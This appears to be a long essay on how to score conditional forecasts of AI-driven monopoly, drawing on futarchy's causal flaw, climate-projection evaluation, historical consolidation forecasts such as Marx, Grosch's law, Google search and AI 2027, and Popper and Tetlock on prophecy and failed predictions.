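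The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this does not follow, because such a price gives P(A|B), the probability of A when people observe B, and not P(A|do(B)), the probability of A when they bring B about. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D has at most a small effect. Dynomight had already compared conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same weakness, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*.

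Better locations could both make a grocery chain dominant and help it afford a central AI system. Measuring the conditions in 2030 and the outcome afterwards would mean that a monopoly in 2035 cannot have caused a chain to centralise five years earlier, but location could still explain both.

Promising to follow the market doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on two coins, and the organiser will toss only the coin with the higher price. Everyone knows that coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. There is a 59 per cent chance that coin B always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the contract will pay $1.

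Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment. Traders bid B far above A, although they all knew that A was more likely to land heads. Bailey revealed the type of coin B a day before trading closed, and the prices were accurate by the close.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in this example are badly biased, but argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. Organisers can avoid it by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing a decision just before they make it. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

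Randomising some decisions also works, as both sides accept. In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines rolling two dice and tossing a coin to decide the policy if both dice show one. The price that assumes a double one then gives the policy's effect, because only the coin determined the choice. The drawback is again annulment, since a double one comes up once in 36 rolls on average and the market would return the stakes about 97 per cent of the time.

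A commenter on Dynomight's post offered a different defence, arguing that the distortion mainly affects options that are unlikely to be chosen, because traders can bid on them with little risk of losing money. As an option becomes more likely, traders have to care what would happen if it were chosen, so the market might still rank the best option first even if the other prices were wrong. The commenter gave no general proof, and Dynomight pointed to the two coins as a counterexample.

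Hanson's remedies help with some of the decisions relevant to the monopoly forecast. A competition authority about to rule on a merger could announce the date of its ruling and open a market the day before. It would have to be careful about letting its officials trade, since they might profit by changing the ruling. The remedies don't help with whether groceries become centrally run, because hundreds of chains make that choice over several years, using information that traders don't have. Randomised comparisons between a chain's regions would be a better guide to the effects of central AI.

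A conditional price can still be a good forecast. If the claimant and the sceptic only want to know who predicts better, P(A|B) is the right quantity. The causal objection matters when somebody uses P(A|B) to choose a policy.

### A forecast that regulators act on

Suppose the conditions hold in 2030 and the claimant's forecast of 0.8 worries the competition authorities. They break up the largest chain, and no monopoly forms. The claimant receives a Brier score of 0.64, the same as if the theory had been wrong, although the forecast may have helped prevent the monopoly.

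Some proposals would make this happen on purpose. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests that AI systems with access to a developer's code and research should forecast the risk of disaster, and that their forecasts should trigger regulation. If the forecast risk rose too high, the developer would have to pause until it fell. A forecast that causes a pause should often be followed by no disaster, so anyone who judged the forecasts without accounting for the pause would mistake the best warnings for false alarms.

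One solution is to add "without structural intervention" to the conditions. Abaluck does something similar in an example about an AI-enabled biological disaster, where the forecast assumes that the developer releases a model without certain listed safeguards. The monopoly question would need a similar list of structural interventions, which might include a binding order to sell shops or divide the company but exclude fines. Without a list, the claimant could cite almost any government action to have the question annulled.

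Even a well-defined exception for regulatory intervention reduces how often the forecast can be scored. If the conditions have a probability of 0.3 and regulators intervene in half of those cases, the claimant's forecast receives a score only 15 per cent of the time. The remaining cases may also be misleading. Imagine 100 industries that meet the conditions, 80 of which would become monopolies without intervention. Regulators can see which industries are in danger, and they break up the leader in 60 of those 80. Of the 40 industries where they don't intervene, 20 become monopolies. The claimant's forecast of 0.8 looks far too high against this rate of 50 per cent, although it was correct for what would have happened without any intervention.

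The alternative is to forecast the intervention as well. The claimant gives a probability of intervention under the conditions, say 0.5, and then a probability of monopoly in each case, say 0.1 with intervention and 0.8 without. The forecast for monopoly under the conditions becomes

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.

If regulators break up the leader and no monopoly follows, the claimant scores 0.25 for the forecast of intervention and 0.01 for the forecast of what happened next. The intervention annuls the 0.8 forecast, but the other two still test the claimant. The claimant also has to admit that a monopoly is less likely than not, which an exception for intervention would have hidden.

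This is the better default, because anyone who warns the public about monopoly should have a view on whether the public will listen. It does require the claimant to allow for the effect of the forecast itself. Suppose regulators are so attentive that the probability of intervention equals whatever probability of monopoly the claimant publishes. If the claimant publishes p, the true probability of monopoly is

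p × 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.7p.

The forecast p is accurate only if it equals the true probability after publication, which happens when p is about 0.47. Publishing 0.8 would reduce the true probability to 0.24, and publishing 0.24 would leave it at 0.63.

Neither method determines what regulators should do. Abaluck notes that regulators would ideally know how much each possible remedy changes the risk, but that such forecasts depend heavily on the remedy's details. A forced sale of a hundred shops and a complete break-up of the leader would need separate forecasts.

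### When a condition comes partly true

A yes-or-no condition discards information about near misses. If central AI systems made 45 per cent of the relevant decisions in 2030 instead of the required half, the judges would have to annul the forecast that assumed the conditions would hold, even if the industry had changed almost exactly as the claimant described.

Climate scientists have faced the same problem. A projection of global warming depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on how much gas people will emit. Emissions depend largely on economics and politics, so a good climate model can give a bad temperature forecast if its users assume the wrong emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated the two sources of error in 17 projections from models published since 1970.

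The first test simply compared projected and observed warming over time. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero, and 10 of the 17 projections met this criterion.

They then compared the warming with the change in radiative forcing, which measures how much greenhouse gases and other influences alter the balance of energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. For both the model and the real world, they calculated

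implied warming for doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model that assumed too much forcing but responded to it correctly would give the right ratio. By this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But it assumed that forcing would grow 27 per cent faster than it did, mainly because of methane and industrial gases called halocarbons. Adjusting for that (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an overestimate of roughly 21 per cent for each unit of forcing, which was within the range of uncertainty. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature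 change* later presented a selection of the projections with and without this adjustment.

The correction did not raise the models' average skill score, which was 0.69 by either method, where 1 is perfect and zero is no better than assuming no change. Several models from the 1970s had predicted about the right temperatures by luck. They ignored the time that oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. One of them, published by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, passed the simple comparison but failed the corrected one.

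A correction also requires agreement about which errors belong to the assumption and which to the model. McKitrick (2020), in an outline of the study, points out that emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model, but a submodel converts them into gas concentrations and then into forcing. An error in that submodel is a scientific error, yet a comparison based on forcing would treat it as part of the wrong assumption.

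The same method could test the monopoly forecast if the claimant stated in advance how the leader's market share should change as central AI spreads. Suppose the claimant expects central systems' share of decisions to rise from 10 to 60 per cent and the largest chain's share of sales to rise from 25 to 75 per cent, or one percentage point of sales for each percentage point of decisions. Ten years later, central systems make only 35 per cent of decisions, a rise of 25 points. If the largest chain has 45 per cent of sales, its share has risen by 20 points, and the ratio is 0.8, fairly close to the predicted 1. If it has 30 per cent, the ratio is 0.2, and the slow spread of AI explains only part of the error.

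Unlike this forecaster, climate scientists have a physical reason to expect a roughly constant ratio when forcing changes slowly, and they can estimate forcing independently of temperature. Their method still failed for Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stopped growing after 2000. That scenario differed too much from what happened for the ratio to be a fair test of the model. Similarly, if central AI hardly spread, a small change in market share for an unrelated reason could produce an enormous but meaningless ratio.

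Markets may also change suddenly instead of in proportion to the share of decisions that central systems make. A claimant might expect little to happen until that share reaches half, after which the leader quickly drives out its rivals. This is a legitimate forecast if the claimant draws the curve beforehand. The curve would show almost no change when central systems make 35 per cent of decisions, so a 20-point rise in the leader's market share at that stage would be evidence against it, even though the industry had moved closer to monopoly.

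## How earlier forecasts of consolidation turned out

People have been predicting consolidation for more than 150 years, so the outcomes of some forecasts are now known. Hardly any of the forecasts came with resolution criteria, so anyone grading them must first decide what the forecaster meant. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily grade them too generously or too harshly.

### Marx on large and small capitals

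In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that competition destroys small firms. Firms compete on price, and labour is more productive on a large scale, so "the larger capitals beat the smaller". Credit speeds up the process by giving firms that are already large access to other people's savings. Marx used "centralisation" to mean existing firms absorbing one another, as opposed to growing by reinvesting their own profits.

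Marx's condition is nearly the same as the second condition of the AI argument, that competition rewards consolidation. His outcome is less definite. He wrote that centralisation in an industry would reach its limit if all the capital invested there merged into one, but not that any industry would get that far. He gave no date, and in the third volume of *Capital* he mentioned opposing forces that keep splitting capital up. Friedrich Engels went further in a note to the 1890 edition, observing that British and American trusts were already trying to unite the large firms of an industry into one company with a practical monopoly.

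Marx's claim that large firms gain on small ones is narrow enough to check, although Karl Popper attacked his wider historical prophecies. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann checked it for the United States in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). They estimated how much the largest firms owned from tables that the American tax authorities have long published, which group corporations by size. The top 1 per cent of corporations held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 per cent in the 2010s. The share of the top 0.1 per cent rose from about 47 to 88 per cent.

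Until the 1970s concentration rose mostly in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards mostly in services, retailing and wholesaling. Industries where concentration rose more also tended to invest more in research and information technology, and their output grew faster. If the large firms had gained mainly by restricting supply to raise prices, their industries should have grown more slowly. Kwon and colleagues conclude that economies of scale have become stronger, which is close to Marx's mechanism.

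None of this amounts to monopoly. The United States has roughly six million corporations, so the top 0.1 per cent contains about 6,000 firms, many of which compete with each other. The ranking also combines banks, car makers and grocers, so it cannot show whether any of them dominates a market. A chain that opens shops in a hundred towns raises national concentration but may add a competitor in each town.

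The trusts did less well than Engels expected. The American Sugar Refining Company owned about 95 per cent of the country's refining capacity in 1892, but about fifteen years later competitors had taken roughly half the market.

Eduard Bernstein, a German socialist, disputed Marx's forecast in 1899. Citing the German industrial censuses of 1882 and 1895, he argued that small and medium-sized businesses were multiplying instead of dying out. The number of firms has grown since then, as Bernstein expected, but the share held by the largest has also grown, as Marx predicted. Marx's forecast of monopoly itself cannot be judged because he did not say when monopoly would come or how often.

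### Grosch's law and the computer utility

Herbert Grosch, an American computing pioneer, proposed in 1953 that a computer's power grows with the square of its price, so that twice the money buys four times the power. It follows that the cost of providing an amount of computing P is proportional to √P. If N suppliers each provide an equal part of it, their total cost is proportional to

N × √(P/N) = √N × √P.

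Grosch's law held that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost, so four equal suppliers would together spend twice as much as one to provide the same computing power, and a hundred would spend ten times as much. If the law had held for machines of every size, computing would have been an extreme natural monopoly. Several studies in the 1960s found that it fitted the machines then on sale, although some sceptics suspected that IBM, which sold most of them, had set its prices to match.

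It seemed to follow that customers would share a few enormous computers. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. Martin Greenberger wrote in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964) that, "barring unforeseen obstacles", an interactive service from an "information utility" might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. Neither man said how many suppliers there would be, but people who made such comparisons usually had a single telephone or electricity company in mind.

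The microprocessor, which Intel began selling in 1971, put a computer's central processor on one chip and reversed the advantage of large machines. In 1977 the Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the VAX-11/780, a computer for a whole department, which cost well over $100,000. In 1986 Compaq sold a desktop computer with a processor at least as fast for about $6,500. Haim Mendelson re-examined data on computers of the early 1980s in *Economies of Scale in Computing* (1987) and found no clear saving from buying a larger one.

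As a conditional forecast, the claim would have been that if large machines kept their cost advantage, a few utilities would supply most computing. The advantage disappeared, so a forecasting platform would have annulled the question, and nobody learned whether a lasting advantage would have concentrated supply in this way. Defenders of the forecast have good evidence that its condition failed, because Grosch had stated the condition as a formula that anyone could compare with price lists. People who predicted computer utilities unconditionally, or invested in them, can't use that defense.

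Scale remained an advantage in other parts of the industry. Chips and operating systems are expensive to design but cheap to copy, and Intel and Microsoft came to dominate their markets while the utilities struggled. A forecaster who had predicted "a monopoly in computing" could have claimed success with either company, even though the reasoning behind the forecast had been about something else.

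Greenberger's forecast can be graded, at least roughly, because he gave it a date. In 1960 nearly four-fifths of American households had a telephone. In August 2000 only about 42 per cent had internet access at home, and most of those did their computing on machines they owned. He was therefore too optimistic. Without the date, his forecast of computer utilities would have looked wrong for forty years and then largely right, because Amazon began to sell cloud computing in its modern form in 2006 and three companies now take most of the world's spending on it.

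AI's equivalent of the microprocessor would be a model that runs on a customer's own machine and works well enough that few people pay for a better one. Anyone forecasting a monopoly in the supply of AI should say how likely such a model is.

### Web search, where one firm did win

In the late 1990s Yahoo, AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and several other companies competed to help people find web pages, before Google overtook them. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled, in the American government's case against Google, that the company was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. According to his ruling, Google handled 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020.

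Economists had a theory that could have predicted Google's dominance of web search. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996), W. Brian Arthur explained why one firm often takes most of a market for knowledge-based products. These products cost a lot to develop and little to copy, people want to use what others use, and customers who have learned one product are reluctant to switch. But Arthur also thought that small early accidents could decide the winner, and he made no forecast about search engines. People in the business didn't foresee the result either. In 1999 Excite turned down a chance to buy Google for about $1 million.

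Another theory seemed to point to continued competition. Rahul Telang, Uday Rajan and Tridas Mukhopadhyay argued in *The Market Structure for Internet Search Engines* (2004) that inferior search engines survived, even though the best one was free, because results vary from search to search and a user disappointed by one engine may try another straight away. Inferior engines did survive, and Microsoft's Bing still handled about 6 per cent of searches in 2020. But the theory did not predict whether a survivor would have 6 per cent of the market or 40.

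Google already dominated search by the time economists made more specific forecasts. Rufus Pollock concluded in *Is Google the Next Microsoft?* (2010) that the high concentration in search would probably continue. He was right, but anyone could have made the same forecast without economics by assuming that nothing would change. His forecast still compares well with the claim, common at Google in those years, that its competitors were only one click away.

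The causes of Google's dominance are less certain than the dominance itself. More searches give an engine more data to learn from, as the theory requires. But Google also paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default, and about half of American searches came through products covered by such contracts. Mehta found that these deals kept rivals from getting enough searches to improve, but he did not have to decide what Google's share would have been without them. The case is therefore much better evidence for the forecast that search would consolidate than for the claim that competition alone would have produced a monopoly.

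### The AI mergers that were supposed to be inevitable

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel predicted that the "about a dozen" major AI companies would soon merge. He wrote that only two or three major players might remain within two years, and that a few years later there might be only two competitors, the United States and China.

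He seems to have written this in the second half of 2024, since he mentions Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company that started in June 2024, and one reply takes "3-5 years" to mean 2027 to 2029. His two years would therefore end in the second half of 2026, and the three years in the title would end in the second half of 2027.

His condition was that computing power matters more than anything else. He argued that competitors could copy any company's secret methods within 6 to 12 months, so the companies with the most chips would win and the rest would have to join them. Goldstein and Salib make nearly the same observation about copying but conclude the opposite, because they think fast copying lets small developers keep up cheaply. Agreement about how quickly rivals catch up therefore doesn't settle whether they will merge.

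So far the mergers have not happened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) tracks five leading developers separately: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Five is a minimum, since the list leaves out every Chinese developer. Gietelink Oldenziel had suggested, as examples, that xAI might join Meta, that Anthropic and SSI might join Google, and that OpenAI might join Microsoft and Apple, but none of these mergers has taken place.

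Some companies have instead become customers of their rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic rents all of xAI's first large data centre and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year. The deal concentrates the use of chips but leaves both companies in the market. Gietelink Oldenziel had predicted joint ventures as well as mergers, and a generous grader might count the deal as a step in that direction.

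The replies to the post did better. One commenter pointed out that Nvidia seemed to limit how many chips any one customer could buy, and that late entrants could train a competitive model for much less. Another thought the companies wouldn't need to merge, because each could pay for its own giant training system if AI succeeded, and they would stop expanding for a while if it didn't. The scenario in which AI succeeds fits 2026 well. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing power this year, three times as much as last year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter.

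The two-year forecast is failing on an ordinary reading, and only an extraordinary series of mergers before the end of 2026 could make it come true. It can't be given a Brier score, however, because it doesn't state a probability. He asks in the title whether mergers are inevitable, writes in the text that they seem so, and specifically predicts only that there "might" be two or three major players. Those phrases could mean any probability from 0.3 to nearly 1. He also didn't say what makes a company major.

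### How AI 2027 graded its own forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research and pulls ahead of everyone else. It includes many numerical forecasts with dates, several of them about consolidation. The group graded its forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and returned to them in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an accompanying paper by one of the group, projected how much of the world's AI computing power the leading company would use. The usual unit of computing power is the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

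| Forecast | Due | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | Late 2025 | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart | Wrong: the race was closer |
| The leader has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s | Late 2025 | OpenAI had about 1.7 million | Too high |
| China's government brings the country's AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Wrong, or late |
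| The leader uses 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power | End of 2027 | OpenAI used roughly 9 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025 | Not yet due |

The forecast about the lead matters most for monopoly, and the group accepted that it had been wrong. A reader objected that the grade made no sense because the group never said which company was ahead by 0 to 2 months, but a grader needs only the gap between first and second place. The reader also pointed out that the size of the gap depends on the test, because different companies lead in different kinds of work. A fixed index would solve this. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a lead of 3 to 9 months should equal a gap of roughly 4 to 11 points.

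OpenAI's size was much closer to the forecast than its lead was. The scenario gave the leading company $18 billion in annualised revenue, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected the leader's data centres to draw 2 gigawatts in late 2025, and OpenAI's drew 1.9. OpenAI's lead was smaller than forecast because its rivals had grown too. Epoch AI's central estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 1.6 million H100s, so close to OpenAI's 1.7 million that either company may have had more.

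At the end of 2025 OpenAI was ahead of the pace needed to reach the forecast 20 per cent share, slightly if the world's supply means all AI chips sold and well ahead if it means only those running. Dean put the leader's share at about 5 per cent at the end of 2024. To reach 20 per cent in three years at a steady rate, that share would have to grow by a factor of about 1.59 a year, which gives 7.9 per cent at the end of 2025. By then manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were nearly 9 per cent of that. Many of the chips were not yet running, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of those that were.

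Even if the leader does reach 20 per cent, it will be far from a monopoly. In the same projection, Google's AI developers have 16 per cent at the end of 2027 and xAI has 12. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI of how concentration could increase, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent, expand their computing power a third faster each year than the world does, and have about 80 per cent within five years. Ownership is already becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five large technology companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But these figures are for groups of two and five firms, and a forecast of monopoly needs a reason why one firm would defeat the others.

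In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo argues that size brings strong advantages in AI, and he expects winner-take-all competition to intensify as AI research starts to accelerate itself. For that reason, his group's war games usually include only a leading company and a handful of close followers. The small lead in 2025 is evidence against the scenario's starting point, but it hardly tests what would happen after AI research is automated.

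In one of the scenario's two endings, the American president uses emergency powers to shut down the five trailing companies' projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, according to a passage quoted in a comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. One firm would then dominate the supply of AI, but the outcome wouldn't test whether market competition leads to monopoly, because the government would have removed the rivals.

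The forecast about China was the easiest to grade because the event it described would be easy to notice. AI 2027 describes China sending all its new chips, whether made there or smuggled in, to one enormous site from 2026. The site eventually holds 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In August 2026 the group called this part of the story "more of a miss", reasoning that they would probably have heard if the government had combined the country's projects.

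They also estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, which could be used to excuse a missed deadline. At 75 per cent, something due 15 months after publication would take 20 months, so China's consolidation would move from July to December 2026. Adjusting the dates is reasonable for forecasts about AI's abilities, which depend on technical progress, but a government's decision to merge companies may not depend on it in the same way. If the group wants to move that deadline, they should say now how far it can move.

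None of these forecasts came with a probability. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 per cent. A good scenario will therefore probably get a few details wrong, and without probabilities nobody can say how many would be too many.

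### A monopoly that has not appeared, or not yet

*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, an essay from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that predictions of AI monopoly go further than the evidence supports. It says that several years into the boom, after regulatory investigations and heavy investment by companies, lasting market power and clear harm to competition "remain elusive". Its writer had earlier argued, with Dirk Auer, that calls for tougher enforcement were unwarranted or overstated, and the essay is the first in a series intended partly to push back against claims about concentration.

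The essay is a fair answer to people who said that a monopoly in AI models would come quickly or had already arrived, but a weaker one to people who said that it would come eventually. Suppose that in late 2023 a forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a monopoly in frontier models by late 2035, with each of the twelve years equally likely, while a sceptic was certain there would be none. After three years without a monopoly, an observer who started with even odds between the two should still give the forecaster a 46 per cent chance of being right.

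If a monopoly has to last three years before it counts, its absence so far is even less informative. But a claimant can say that a forecast is still open only if it had a deadline. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American developers would more or less merge into a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds no such project and marks the forecast "Open". It can do so because Aschenbrenner gave a date, which most of the warnings that the International Center for Law & Economics has in mind lacked.

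The essay's standard is also vague. It asks whether AI has moved towards monopolistic control of key inputs or towards "layered, dynamic competition", but doesn't say how to tell them apart. Chips are a key input, and Nvidia's share of sales is probably high enough to count as a monopoly by the revenue definition. Readers could reach opposite answers depending on whether they look at chips or models.

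### Why these cases give no base rate

The easiest forecasts to grade had a deadline and an outcome that someone else was already measuring. Epoch AI has its own reasons for estimating who uses the world's chips, and the Census Bureau had no stake in whether Greenberger was right. A precise mechanism helped less. Gietelink Oldenziel explained clearly why companies would merge, but grading the forecast depends on what "major" and "might" mean. The AI Futures Project also made grading easier by publishing its quantitative predictions and their results in a spreadsheet, where critics can check each one.

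The success rate of the forecasts in this section is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the next forecast of consolidation will come true. Web search is included because one firm won, and people write little about industries in which someone predicted a monopoly but several medium-sized firms carried on as before.

Suppose forecasters predicted monopoly in 100 industries and it occurred in 10. If historians later wrote about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, a reader would find 17 cases, of which 8, or 47 per cent, were monopolies, although the true rate was 10 per cent. Forecasts can also look less accurate than they were if writers prefer famous mistakes, as they often do with predictions about computers.

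A usable base rate would need a rule for choosing forecasts before looking at their results. Researchers could take every prediction of consolidation in a few trade magazines between 1985 and 2005, and have people who don't know what happened record each one's condition, predicted outcome and deadline. Others would then check market shares ten years after each prediction. They would also need a sample of industries with no such predictions. A 10 per cent success rate would be impressive if monopolies formed in 1 per cent of those industries, but would show no forecasting skill if they formed in 10 per cent.

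## How a forecast differs from a prophecy

People who call a forecast of AI monopoly a prophecy usually mean it as an insult. They suspect the forecaster will never admit to being wrong. Karl Popper defined the word more exactly, by the kind of claim someone makes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later studied what experts do when their predictions fail.

### Popper's distinction

In "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", a 1948 lecture, Popper compared economists with physicists. A physicist can say that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal sales. Neither claims that the conditions will occur. A historical prophecy, by contrast, is an unconditional claim about what will happen to a society.

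Scientists sometimes predict events, such as eclipses, without an "if". Astronomers predict eclipses by combining conditional laws with the present positions of the sun, moon and earth. This works centuries ahead because little from outside disturbs the solar system and its movements repeat. Popper thought societies change too much for anyone to forecast their history this way.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper distinguished laws from trends, which continue only while the conditions behind them last. For example, the four largest American retailers have gained market share since the 1970s, but that alone is no reason to expect them to keep gaining it. Popper argued that writers who claimed to know the course of history treated trends as laws because they could not imagine the underlying conditions changing.

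Popper's more general argument was that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Forecasts of AI monopoly are especially vulnerable to this argument because they could fail if an invention let good models run on cheap machines. But a forecaster can give such an invention a probability of 0.2 without knowing how it would work. Popper wrote that his argument still allowed economic theories to be tested by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. A conditional forecast of monopoly is therefore the kind of claim he accepted.

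The Mises Institute, which promotes free-market economics, summarises Popper's distinction as one between "if you want A, do B" and "A will happen". This summary is too narrow to cover the black-market example, which offers no advice. To give advice about monopoly, a forecaster needs a causal claim, such as that banning central pricing systems would keep more grocery chains in business.

### The case against Marx

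Popper's main target was Marxism. In the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he argued that some early Marxist predictions, such as those about the coming revolution, were testable and turned out to be false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper had known Marxists in Vienna after the First World War who found confirmation of their theory on every page of the newspaper.

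Popper made a similar complaint about the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He observed that either psychologist's theory could explain equally well why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and why another dies trying to save a child. A believer in AI monopoly could make the same mistake by treating a developer's closure as consolidation and a new developer as a future takeover target.

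In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that wealth need not keep concentrating under capitalism, because governments can intervene. He did not deny that unrestrained capitalism tends to concentrate wealth.

Marx's defenders reply that he described tendencies rather than a fixed future. Marx wrote in *Capital* that his general law of accumulation is "modified in its working by many circumstances". In a letter of 1877 he protested that a critic had turned his account of Western Europe into a theory of the path every people must follow. Maurice Cornforth, a British Marxist, argued in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (1968) that Marx's theory excludes some combinations of technology and social organisation, so evidence could count against it.

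The defence is partly convincing. Marx was more careful than many of his followers, but he also wrote of tendencies working "with iron necessity towards inevitable results". A tendency is hardly easier to test than an inevitable result if unlisted circumstances can modify it. To make the claim testable, Marx would have had to say which circumstances could stop large firms from absorbing small ones, and how strong they would have to be.

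A prophecy can also help cause the event it predicts. Jordan (1963) discusses self-fulfilling prophecies in *Philosophy and Ideology*, where a false belief becomes true by changing people's behaviour. If investors became convinced that only one AI developer could survive, they might stop funding the others. A monopoly would then follow even if a second developer could have competed at reasonable cost. The forecast would have come true, but the theory about costs behind it would still be wrong.

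### When an "if" is not enough

A conditional forecast can't be tested if nobody measures whether its condition was met. For example, a forecaster might say, "If AI becomes truly central to the economy, one firm will probably dominate." If nobody measures how central AI is, the forecaster can decide after the event whether the condition held.

Other forecasters state a measurable condition and then treat it as certain. Suppose a writer gives monopoly a probability of 0.8 if central AI systems run grocery retailing by 2030, and adds that they obviously will do so. The writer has given monopoly an overall probability of 0.8. If central systems are still rare in 2030, someone who gave the condition a probability of 0.3 could cancel the forecast, but this writer should not be able to. Scorers should treat the original claim as an ordinary prediction and score the writer's confidence about central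 systems separately.

An unconditional forecast is legitimate, but the writer needs evidence that central systems will spread as well as evidence about what happens if they do. A prophecy, as I use the word here, claims knowledge of the future but omits that evidence or leaves no way for events to count against the claim.

### What experts did after they were wrong

Tetlock studied politics and economics, where experts regularly make conditional forecasts. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he reported two studies of professional observers of world politics. In the first, they judged claims that history had nearly taken a different course. Experts tended to reject such claims when the alternative would have undermined their favourite theory.

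The second study examined experts whose conditional forecasts could be compared with events. Those who had been wrong readily accepted that history had nearly gone differently if this meant they had almost been right. In both studies, the experts who most wanted simple and settled explanations showed the bias most strongly. Experts who vigorously defended their failed forecasts tended to remain confident in their views, while the others became less confident.

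A much larger project, involving 284 experts over almost 20 years, led to Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives the total as 82,361 probability estimates. Events that experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not happen.

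Tetlock also asked some experts how probable an outcome was if their own view was correct, and how probable it was if a rival view was correct. Once the outcome was known, he could use these estimates and Bayes's rule to calculate how much the experts should have changed their minds. Those who had been wrong usually changed their minds less than that. "Hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea, were more stubborn than "foxes", who drew on several.

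In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that neither American conservatives nor liberals expected Mikhail Gorbachev's radical reforms, yet almost everyone felt vindicated afterwards. Conservatives, for example, had thought that the Soviet system could not change, but then said that American pressure had forced it to.

### Four defences of a failed forecast

Tetlock's list of the defences experts gave for their forecasts is useful because some of those defences can be true. The list includes bad timing, near misses and bad luck, according to CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Tetlock also found experts who said that the conditions for their forecast were never met or that an outside shock had intervened.

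Suppose a claimant answered the earlier question about American groceries by giving monopoly a probability of 0.8 if the conditions held, and no monopoly had formed by the end of 2040.

The claimant might say that the conditions were never met. This defence is legitimate if the auditors found that central systems made only 40 per cent of decisions in 2030, when the question required half, but not if they found 55 per cent and the claimant now says the systems weren't intelligent enough. A claimant who uses it should also have been ready to refuse credit if a monopoly had formed without the conditions being met. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) points out that "all else equal" can always provide an excuse, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

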